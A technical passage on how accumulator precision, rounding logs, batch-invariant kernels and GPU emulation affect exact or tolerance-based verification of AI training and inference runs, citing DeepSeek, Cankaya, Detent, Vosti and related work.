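| Nvidia V100 (FP16 only) | 23 digits, 4 products | not available |
| Nvidia A100 | 24 digits, 8 products | not available |
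| Nvidia L40S | 24 digits, 8 products | 13 digits, 16 products |
| Nvidia H100 | 25 digits, 16 products | 13 digits, 32 products |
| Nvidia B200 | 25 digits, 16 products | 25 digits, 32 products |
| AMD MI100 | all digits, 4 products (2 for bfloat16) | not available |
| AMD MI300X | 24 digits, 8 products | 24 digits, 16 products |

The MI100 adds the products in each block exactly and rounds once per block. But a block holds at most four products, so a sum of 4,096 products still needs at least 1,024 roundings, and the result depends on how the products are grouped.

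The accumulator's width can vary even within one chip. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one FP8 instruction on the H100 keeps 13 bits, while another converts the inputs to FP16 first and keeps 25. Chips of similar width can also round differently, so two chips can both satisfy a demand for "FP32 accumulation" and still give different answers. Xie and colleagues computed 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 with FP16 inputs on a model of the MI300X and got −0.25, because that chip rounds down when it aligns the numbers for addition. Nvidia's chips round towards zero, which gives 0.

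### The narrow accumulator in DeepSeek-V3's training

DeepSeek ran into the 13-digit limit when it trained DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model, in FP8 on Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same design as the H100. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the chips kept only about 14 significant bits, the leading digit and the 13 after the point. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%, or between two and a half and five bfloat16 steps.

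To fix this, they moved each partial sum out of the tensor core after every 128 products and added it to an FP32 total on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. They found that 128 was the shortest interval that improved precision significantly without much overhead. While one group of threads moves its partial sums, another can use the tensor core. In trials on two smaller models, the FP8 training loss stayed within 0.25% of the bfloat16 loss. These trials tested their whole FP8 method, which also used finer scaling, so they do not isolate the benefit of the FP32 sum.

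The 2% is rounding error, so two parties who used the same instruction on the same type of chip, and added in the same order, would still get identical results. But if the trainer used an H800 and the verifier a B200, nearly all of that error would appear in the comparison. Agreeing on an accumulator, whether wide or narrow, would remove this discrepancy.

### What a wider accumulator does for the tolerance

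Suppose two honest totals between 1 and 2 differ by one unit in the accumulator's last place, and the chip then rounds them to bfloat16. The d/s rule gives these flip rates:

| Accumulator | Difference before rounding | Values that flip | Flips in a million values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 digits after the point | 2⁻¹³ | 1 in 64 | 16,000 |
| FP32, 23 digits | 2⁻²³ | 1 in 65,536 | 15 |
| FP64, 52 digits | 2⁻⁵² | 1 in 35 trillion | almost always none |

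Moving from 13-digit to FP32 accumulation greatly improves an operation-level check. If a cheat moved 1,000 of a million values by one step, a verifier expecting 16,000 honest flips under 13-digit accumulation might mistake the changes for ordinary variation between tensors. With FP32 accumulation, the same changes would raise the count from about 15 to more than 1,000. The tight tolerances that Yao and colleagues measured also depend on FP32 arithmetic.

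The verifier can't get this benefit by using higher precision only for its own sums. If it adds in FP64, its error almost disappears, but the trainer's error remains. If the two errors were independent and equal in size, the root-mean-square difference would fall by only about 30%.

A wider accumulator helps an end-to-end check little, because even one flip can start the cascade. It would have to prevent every flip in the computation to keep the final results the same.

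### Training in FP64 and rounding to FP32

In the 2024 experiment that produced the earlier flip counts, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether extra precision could do this. They trained ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch on 50,000 small images and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. They used three types of Nvidia GPU, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti, in every combination of trainer and auditor.

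Computing in FP64 and rounding each layer's output to FP32, in both the forward and the backward pass, should erase nearly every difference between GPUs, because the gap between adjacent numbers is 537 million times as wide in FP32 as in FP64. But the few values that still rounded differently made the weights diverge. When the auditor copied the trainer's rounding choices from a log, their weights stayed identical throughout training for both models and every pair of GPUs.

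The auditor can't copy every rounding choice. Suppose the trainer's value is just below an FP32 number and rounds up to it, while the auditor's value is just above that number and rounds down to it. The results already match, but if the auditor copied "up", it would round to the next FP32 number and create a difference. The trainer therefore records "up" or "down" only if the unrounded value is farther than a threshold τ from its rounded value, and so fairly close to the midpoint between two FP32 numbers. Otherwise it records "ignore".

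The threshold, τ, is at least a quarter of an FP32 step, and the midpoint between representable numbers is at half a step. Srivastava and colleagues tuned τ for each type of layer by running random inputs on pairs of GPUs and finding the largest value that still covered every flip. It was 0.305 of a step for convolutions, 0.465 for linear layers and 0.499 for normalisation layers. If values are spread evenly between representable numbers, about 39% of convolution outputs need a recorded direction, compared with 7% for linear layers and 0.2% for normalisation layers.

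These are the averages for one training step with rounding to FP32:

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | about 456 million | about 92 million |
| Choices the auditor had to correct | 25 | 21 |
| Log at one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Trainer's time, relative to no rounding or logging | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Auditor's time, relative to no rounding or logging | 1.3 | 1.7 |

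The packing puts five three-way entries into each byte. The time ratios appear to leave out the extra time FP64 itself takes, since the baseline is the original training without rounding or writing to disk. Srivastava and colleagues list the slowness of higher-precision training as a separate limitation.

Almost all of the log went unused, and coarser rounding reduced the corrections to zero, which seemed to make the log unnecessary. Keeping six fewer digits than FP32 did not change ResNet-50's accuracy, though training took longer. A scheme without logs might therefore use very precise arithmetic and round coarsely enough to erase all the differences. But an average of zero corrections in the measured steps doesn't guarantee zero over a whole run, and a single rounding flip can make the two runs start to diverge.

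### An estimate for bfloat16

The experiment stored FP32 values, whereas large models mostly round to bfloat16 or narrower formats after sums of roughly FP32 precision. The d/s rule can estimate how often values would flip in that case. For ResNet-50, 25 flips in 456 million values imply a typical difference of about 30 FP64 steps between GPUs. If FP32 arithmetic left totals 30 FP32 steps apart, about one value in 2,200 would flip, because one bfloat16 step contains 65,536 FP32 steps.

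The last column applies the same rates to the 4.3 trillion gradient values that the feed-forward blocks of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model produce in each training step. Only the count of 25 was measured.

| Arithmetic and stored format | Share of values that flip | ResNet-50, flips per training step | Nvidia's model, flips per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, stored in FP32 | 1 in 18 million | 25 | 240,000 |
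| FP64, stored in bfloat16 | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 0.0004 | 4 |
| FP32, stored in bfloat16 | 1 in 2,200 | 205,000 | 1.9 billion |

The figure of 205,000 depends on the assumed difference, and would be about 56,000 with the 2⁻²⁰ used in the earlier examples. Either way, an auditor of ordinary mixed-precision training would have to correct thousands of times as many choices as in the experiment.

FP64 arithmetic with bfloat16 storage comes much closer to eliminating flips, but some remain. The estimate gives about 30 flips over ResNet-50's training run of about 78,000 steps, and about four in every training step of Nvidia's model. Higher precision alone is therefore unlikely to make a large model's final weights match across different equipment.

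The log would also exceed 230 GB for a training step of 6 million tokens, even for a model as small as GPT-2, whose log takes 20 MB for 512 tokens. Su and colleagues avoid such logs by accepting small differences in the gradients. When they saved evidence only every 2,000 training steps, the checks added 14.3% to the computation of unverified training. Compared with a method based on deterministic replay, they report 4.75 times less added computation and about 1,150 times less evidence to store and send. However, their verifier accepts any deviation inside the tolerance, whereas a rounding log allows an exact match.

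### Manipulated logs

To leave a trainer little room to steer the result through the log, the auditor must copy rounding choices only near midpoints. The audit algorithm that Srivastava and colleagues print does not check whether the auditor's value is near one. It reverses the auditor's rounding whenever the log gives the opposite direction. A trainer could therefore log false directions for values far from any midpoint, and the auditor would follow them. The auditor should reject any entry that its own unrounded value cannot justify.

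That test needs a margin for honest differences, which can't always be tiny. The threshold of 0.305 for convolutions implies that some value flipped even though it was almost a fifth of a step from the midpoint, far more than the typical difference. Sums whose terms nearly cancel are a likely cause, because their small totals have fine steps while the rounding errors come from much larger terms.

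Srivastava and colleagues also argue that the remaining freedom is harmless because GPU differences change a model so little. On average, the weights of two runs were 1.1 apart when only the GPU differed and 133.2 apart when the order of the data differed. On this view, a client who accepts any random order should accept any result of altered rounding. The comparison suggests that accidental differences are harmless, but it doesn't test what a trainer could do by choosing the roundings deliberately, which Srivastava and colleagues leave to future work.

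### When narrow inputs make sums exact

A narrow input format can remove the need for a wider accumulator, because products of short numbers have few digits. Every FP4 (E2M1) value is a multiple of 0.5 and no larger than 6, so every product of two is a multiple of 0.25 and no larger than 36. The sum of 32 such products is at most 1,152, or 4,608 quarters, which takes 13 bits. FP32 has 24 bits of precision, so it holds every partial sum exactly, and the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

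The same reasoning gives limits for the other formats. In the table, a product's exponent is the sum of its two inputs' exponents.

| Inputs | Digits in one product | Digits in a sum of 32 with equal exponents | When FP32 is sure to hold a sum of 32 exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 (E2M1) | up to 8 | up to 13 | always, before scaling |
| FP8 (E4M3) | up to 8 | up to 13 | if the exponents differ by no more than a factor of 2,048 |
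| bfloat16 | up to 16 | up to 21 | if the exponents differ by no more than a factor of 8 |

The FP4 entry of 13 digits covers all combinations of exponents because the format's whole range is small. bfloat16 values in a real model vary too much to stay within a factor of 8, so their sums normally round. E4M3 sums of 32 products can be exact when the inputs are of similar size, but sometimes they round. For example, 8 × 8 is 64, and the square of E4M3's smallest nonzero value is 2⁻¹⁸. If an FP32 accumulator adds 2⁻¹⁸ to 64 twice, both additions round back to 64. If it adds the two small products first, the total is 64 + 2⁻¹⁷. For a sum of 4,096 products, E4M3's safe exponent range shrinks to a factor of 16.

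These limits assume an FP32 accumulator. The H100's 13-digit FP8 accumulator has only one binary digit to spare for 32 E4M3 products, so it drops digits much more often.

FP4 sums are also no longer guaranteed to be exact once they extend over several blocks with different shared scales. A sum of 4,096 MXFP4 products covers 128 blocks. Each block's total stays exact when multiplied by its power-of-two scales, but the totals then have different exponents. FP32 can still hold the whole sum exactly if the blocks' combined scales (the product of the two inputs' scales) differ by no more than a factor of 16. NVFP4's scales are not limited to powers of two, so applying them can add significant bits. A block of 16 products needs up to 19 bits after scaling, which leaves less room for the sum across blocks.

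Xie and colleagues found that the FP4 instructions on Nvidia's latest chips add these short products exactly in groups of 16 and apply the scales without error. The instructions then add four groups to the running total, keep 35 bits after the binary point and round to FP32. A sum of 4,096 products can therefore lose digits at only 64 steps. Results may still differ between chips, but much less than if the chips rounded after every product.

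### What wider accumulation costs

Engineers keep accumulators narrow because full rounding after every addition needs relatively expensive circuits, and neural networks tolerate the errors. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) asks chip makers for FP32 accumulation or for a width that users can adjust, so that they can trade speed for accuracy. The cost to a trainer depends mostly on the chip:

| Option | Cost |
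|---|---|
| FP8 or FP4 on a B200, as built | none, since the accumulator already keeps at least 25 digits |
| FP8 on an H100, moving partial sums to FP32 every 128 products | little, according to DeepSeek |
| FP8 inputs on an H100's 16-bit units | most of FP8's speed advantage, which is twofold in theory |
| FP64 arithmetic | the speed advantage of narrow formats, plus 8 bytes for each value instead of 1 for FP8 or half a byte for FP4 |

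Since the B200 already has the wider accumulator, a verifier gains nothing by demanding it there. For an H100, the verifier should first check whether it can run the same instruction with the same order of addition. If so, the narrow accumulator causes no discrepancy, and the agreement only has to specify the instruction and how often partial sums move to FP32. If the verifier has a different chip, it can reasonably demand regular moves to FP32 for operation-level checks. These add little overhead, and trainers already have reasons to want them. FP64 would add far more overhead and still couldn't guarantee identical weights. LayerCast's FP32 arithmetic also gives up much of the speed of narrow formats.

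Requiring higher-precision accumulation is most useful for sums outside the matrix units, such as the bfloat16 sums across chips in Nvidia's 4-bit recipe. Adding those partial results in FP32 would make the differences caused by summation order thousands of times smaller before the final rounding. It would double the data the chips exchange for those sums, from two bytes per value to four, but the matrix multiplications could stay in FP4.

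## Whether exact reproduction makes tolerances unnecessary

Committed seeds and wider accumulators are both meant to reduce honest discrepancy, but some researchers think a verifier can usually eliminate it. The same chip, software and batch produce the same rounding errors every time, so a verifier who knows the set-up can require identical bits, whatever the accumulator's width. The evidence for this view is strong for inference on a disclosed set-up and weaker for training. Where rounding is stochastic, exact reproduction also requires the same random draws, so a shared seed is essential.

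### Repeating a run on the same set-up

The main tests come from a June 2026 paper by Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya rented GPUs from two cloud companies and ran the standard programs vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers without deterministic settings, mostly on prompts of about 10,000 tokens. The tests compared log-probabilities and, where the software exposed them, values from inside the model. In comparisons of text generation, every run processed the same tokens.

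With the set-up fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit in bfloat16, FP8, and 8-bit and 4-bit integer formats. Some integer models were exceptions, including Qwen3-8B with weights compressed by GPTQ. Its results repeated exactly with vLLM's Marlin kernel but varied when Cankaya turned Marlin off. With Marlin off, vLLM used a kernel with atomic additions, in which GPU threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive.

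Different cards of the same GPU model gave identical results, and so did some closely related models. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. But the A40 and the A100 gave different results, although both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation. A verifier should therefore test whether two GPU models match before treating them as equivalent.

The effects of software updates were just as unpredictable. Updating CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B by 1 to 5%. Updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, because the update did not modify that chip's kernels.

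Adding other requests to a batch usually changed the first request's results, but some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, could give the same bits. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. The text of the other requests never affected the results in these tests. But it can affect them in FP8 if the whole batch shares one scale, and the verifier would then need every request in the batch.

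### Predicting a GPU's results on a CPU

A verifier that lacks the provider's type of GPU could imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 blocks.

For matrix multiplication, the emulator copies the tensor core's block-by-block addition. It adds the blocks in the same order because the running total affects which of the next block's digits are lost.

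Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots need a different method because GPUs calculate them with approximate circuits, whose results can be up to two FP32 steps from the correctly rounded value. Cankaya ran these operations on every possible input and saved the results for the emulator to look up. The results for the exponential alone take up 4 GB.

The emulator must also round at every point where the GPU does, including each conversion to bfloat16. The compiler affects some of these points. In the attention calculation, for example, it merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.

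With kernels from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library, the emulator matched a feed-forward block bit for bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100, it also matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in an attention block, as well as a forward pass through the complete model. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library, so Cankaya catalogued which cuBLAS kernel runs for each matrix shape. The emulator matched those kernels too, except for short inputs on the H100. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of one multiplication's outputs differed because cuBLAS used a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet.

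*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. Its software reproduces tensor-core multiplication on a CPU for three generations of Nvidia GPUs in FP16, bfloat16 and FP8. The software matched the hardware in all 100,000 random tests, but it has not yet been built into a complete model.

Emulation is slow, but the verifier needs to check only a sample. Cankaya considers 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Three server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day. Cankaya estimates that imitating the GPU's rounding would multiply the work by at least ten, which would require about 30 processors. For 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens, Cankaya gives 275 processors before that overhead, assuming they run at peak speed. At the 60% utilization assumed for the smaller sample, the number is about 460, or 4,600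 with the overhead.

The provider doesn't have to store all its intermediate values for such a check. It can publish a hash of one late result, such as the last layer's hidden state at the final token, and the verifier can compute the same hash.

### What the provider must record

Cankaya lists the facts that a verifier needs:

| Fact | What it determines |
|---|---|
| GPU model | how the chip adds products and approximates special functions |
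| Exact weights, in the format served | the numbers that enter each multiplication |
| Parallel layout, for prefill and for generation | how the GPUs divide and combine sums |
| Software versions and custom kernels | which kernels run and in what order they add |
| Batch size at each forward pass | which kernel the library chooses |
| Each request's stage and length, if one pass mixes prefill and generation | the shapes of the matrices |

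Most of these facts rarely change. Batch size changes more often, but recording it takes only one integer per forward pass. The verifier also needs the sampling settings and seed to reproduce the chosen tokens.

The provider may also need to record how much of each prompt came from the server's cache. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server may already hold part of a prompt from an earlier request. Reusing that part changes how the attention kernel groups its sums.

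Leaving out one fact about the original run can prevent a match. *ScaleRLT* (2026) replayed text from looped transformers, models that run the same layers several times. Replays with the original batch composition, schedule and kernel matched in all 167 test conditions. Replays of a single request on its own never matched if the original batch had held two or more requests.

### Kernels that give the same result in any batch

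A provider can avoid recording batch sizes by using batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the most likely token chosen at every step. With ordinary kernels, there were 80 different answers among the 1,000. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

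Thinking Machines did this mainly by using one configuration for every matrix multiplication and by cutting long attention sums into pieces of a fixed size. Ordinary kernels adjust both to keep the GPU busy, so fixing them slows the computation. A test with 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the developers had made little effort to optimize the code.

Serving programs have since added deterministic modes based on this idea. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang's mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36% on large sets of requests. The mode also slows every request in a batch, even if only one needs exact results. When one of 11 requests needed them, throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

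Their alternative, LLM-42, first generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups so that the kernels always add in the same order. If a token differs, the system keeps the text before it, substitutes the recomputed token and continues from there. In the same test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

Users of LLM-42 mark the requests that need exact results. This weakens verification, because a dishonest provider can see which answers somebody might check and could use a cheaper model for the others. Marking every request would solve this, but when Xin and colleagues tried it, the typical response took 3.9 to 5.1 times as long as with their own method, Detent.

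Detent builds on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results change because the server picks different kernels for different batches. Detent finds the few values that control this choice and fixes them before serving begins. On two models, each spread over four H100s, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as standard settings. The built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. But Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. In the worst mismatch between tuning and traffic, it took 4.17 times as long as when correctly tuned.

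DeepSeek has used batch-invariant kernels for training and inference of a large commercial model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced cuBLAS with its own library and wrote two attention kernels that add in the same order, one for full batches and one for the leftover work that would otherwise leave parts of the GPU idle. The paper calls the overhead "minimal" overall and "negligible" for generating text, but gives no figures. Detent's measurements make a small overhead plausible.

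Batch-invariant kernels give the same results at any batch size, so an inspector cannot use those results to detect unreported requests to a server. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on batch size.

### FP8, FP4 and different numbers of GPUs

Detent is not batch-invariant in FP8 if the whole batch shares a scale, so Xin and colleagues recommend per-token or fixed scales.

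For FP4, *CertiSum* (2026) describes a method for bit-identical MXFP4 training across hardware platforms and parallel layouts. Its developers also tested inference with Qwen3-8B on AMD's MI350X chips. They generated 64 tokens for each of 32 questions, first one question at a time on one GPU, and then in batches of four on one GPU and on four:

| Method | Same text, batch of 4 on one GPU | Same text, batch of 4 on four GPUs |
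|---|---|---|
| CertiSum, MXFP4 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| MXFP4 version used for comparison | 31 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Deterministic bfloat16 | 29 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

CertiSum's log-probabilities also matched bit for bit. The other two methods were deterministic, giving identical results when nothing changed, but that alone did not make them independent of the layout.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* makes bfloat16 results independent of the number of GPUs that share a layer. Its kernels combine partial sums in one fixed tree, both within each GPU and between GPUs. Detent does not do this, so its results match only if the provider and verifier split each layer across the same number of GPUs.

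### Atomic additions in training

Cankaya tested only inference. Training adds the backward pass, where atomic additions are more common, and recording the set-up cannot make these additions repeatable. The widely used attention kernel FlashAttention-3 uses them in some versions of its backward pass, and so do some normalization kernels.

The trainer has to choose a different kernel. FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic setting that makes groups of threads add in turn. Thinking Machines notes that another common version avoids atomic additions by recalculating some values, which takes 40% more arithmetic. DeepSeek gives each of the GPU's processing units its own space for partial sums, then adds the sums in a fixed order. Trainers have their own reason to do this, since repeatable runs make it easier to find the cause of a sudden jump in the loss.

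If a trainer keeps a few atomic operations, a verifier that checks each operation separately can still require exact results for all the others. It would check the trainer's outputs for the atomic operations against a tolerance, then copy them and continue from the same numbers as the trainer.

### Closed kernels and undisclosed set-ups

A closed library doesn't prevent exact reproduction if the verifier has the same type of GPU, because the verifier can run the same compiled program without knowing how it works. To emulate the library on other hardware, the verifier needs to know the order of addition. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, worked this out for cuBLAS by feeding it rows that contained only three nonzero numbers: 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny value. The tiny value survives only if the two large numbers cancel before the library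 adds it; otherwise rounding erases it. By moving the large numbers along the row, they found where one group of additions ended and the next began. One scan showed that cuBLAS split a sum of 576 products into three groups of 192.

Yang and colleagues used this method to rebuild cuBLAS's multiplications in FP16, bfloat16 and FP8 for the H100, GB200 and GB300. In FP16 on the GB300, their versions matched cuBLAS on all but 60 of 110,813 random matrix shapes. The 60 mismatches exposed a bug in the nvjet kernel family that makes cuBLAS leave the last few products out of some long sums. An honest provider's results would contain that error, so a verifier who demands identical bits must reproduce it. They have not rebuilt attention kernels. Their versions also run on GPUs, so a verifier would still have to implement the same order of addition in an emulator.

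A bigger problem is that a provider may refuse to disclose its set-up. A treaty can oblige a data centre to report its GPUs, software and batch sizes, but a commercial provider may not want customers to know them, because a log of batch sizes, for example, would show how busy its servers are. Batch-invariant kernels would let the provider keep that log private and disclose only facts that rarely change. A customer who knew nothing about the set-up could try several likely ones, and an exact match with one of them would be strong evidence of honesty. A failure to match would prove nothing, because the provider might have used a set-up the customer did not try.

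### Exact replay of stochastic rounding

An exact comparison fails at the first stochastically rounded tensor unless the verifier has the trainer's random draws. DeepSeek-V4 shows that training can be deterministic and still use stochastic rounding. Machines stochastically round the gradients of its expert layers to bfloat16 before exchanging them, which halves the data to send. Each machine then uses FP32 to add the gradients it receives. DeepSeek wants reproducible training for debugging, and reproducing this step requires repeating the random draws.

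### The case for keeping a tolerance

Supporters of exact replay argue that any tolerance leaves room for cheating. Badash and colleagues object that methods such as *TOPLOC* lack formal guarantees against a provider who deliberately exploits numerical differences. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a commercial verification service, argues that the service could not settle disputes by checking whether two results are equal if even one bit differed without explanation.

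But software designed to give exact results does not always do so. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on one H200. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, every mode they tried failed some comparisons of each kind. These are the results for Gemma in vLLM's mode with the FlashAttention-3 kernel:

| What changed between the runs | Comparisons that matched |
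|---|---|
| Batch size and order | 193 of 296 |
| Size of the pieces in which the server read the prompt | 0 of 90 |
| Token by token or in one pass | 5 of 384 |
| Part of the prompt already in the cache | 11 of 14 |

A verifier who re-ran Gemma's finished answers in one pass and demanded identical bits would reject nearly every honest record. Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, with computer-checked proofs that such changes in how a model is run cannot affect its results. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs more slowly than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang. An engine that repeats its own results exactly may still disagree with a different engine, a problem Chen distinguishes from one implementation varying from run to run.

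Record-keeping errors can also bring back false alarms. If an honest provider logs the wrong batch size for some requests, those requests could fail the exact check. The verifier could replay each failed request with other batch sizes. An exact match would explain the failure, since a result from the wrong model would almost never match by chance. But a provider that had secretly added a request to the batch would produce the same pattern.

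Statistical methods such as *DiFR* require much less from the provider, but pooling honest runs from varied equipment can hide small changes. Cankaya measured what a verifier can still detect when it replays a computation on a different type of GPU without emulation. The table compares the effect of each undeclared change with the ordinary difference between an A100 and an H100. A value near 1 means the change cannot be distinguished from the hardware difference.

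| Undeclared change | Prefill | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weight format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Method of computing attention | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | not tested |

A customer who suspects a provider of serving a different weight format can therefore check the outputs against a tolerance, even on different hardware, but an inspector looking for unreported requests in a batch needs exact replay.
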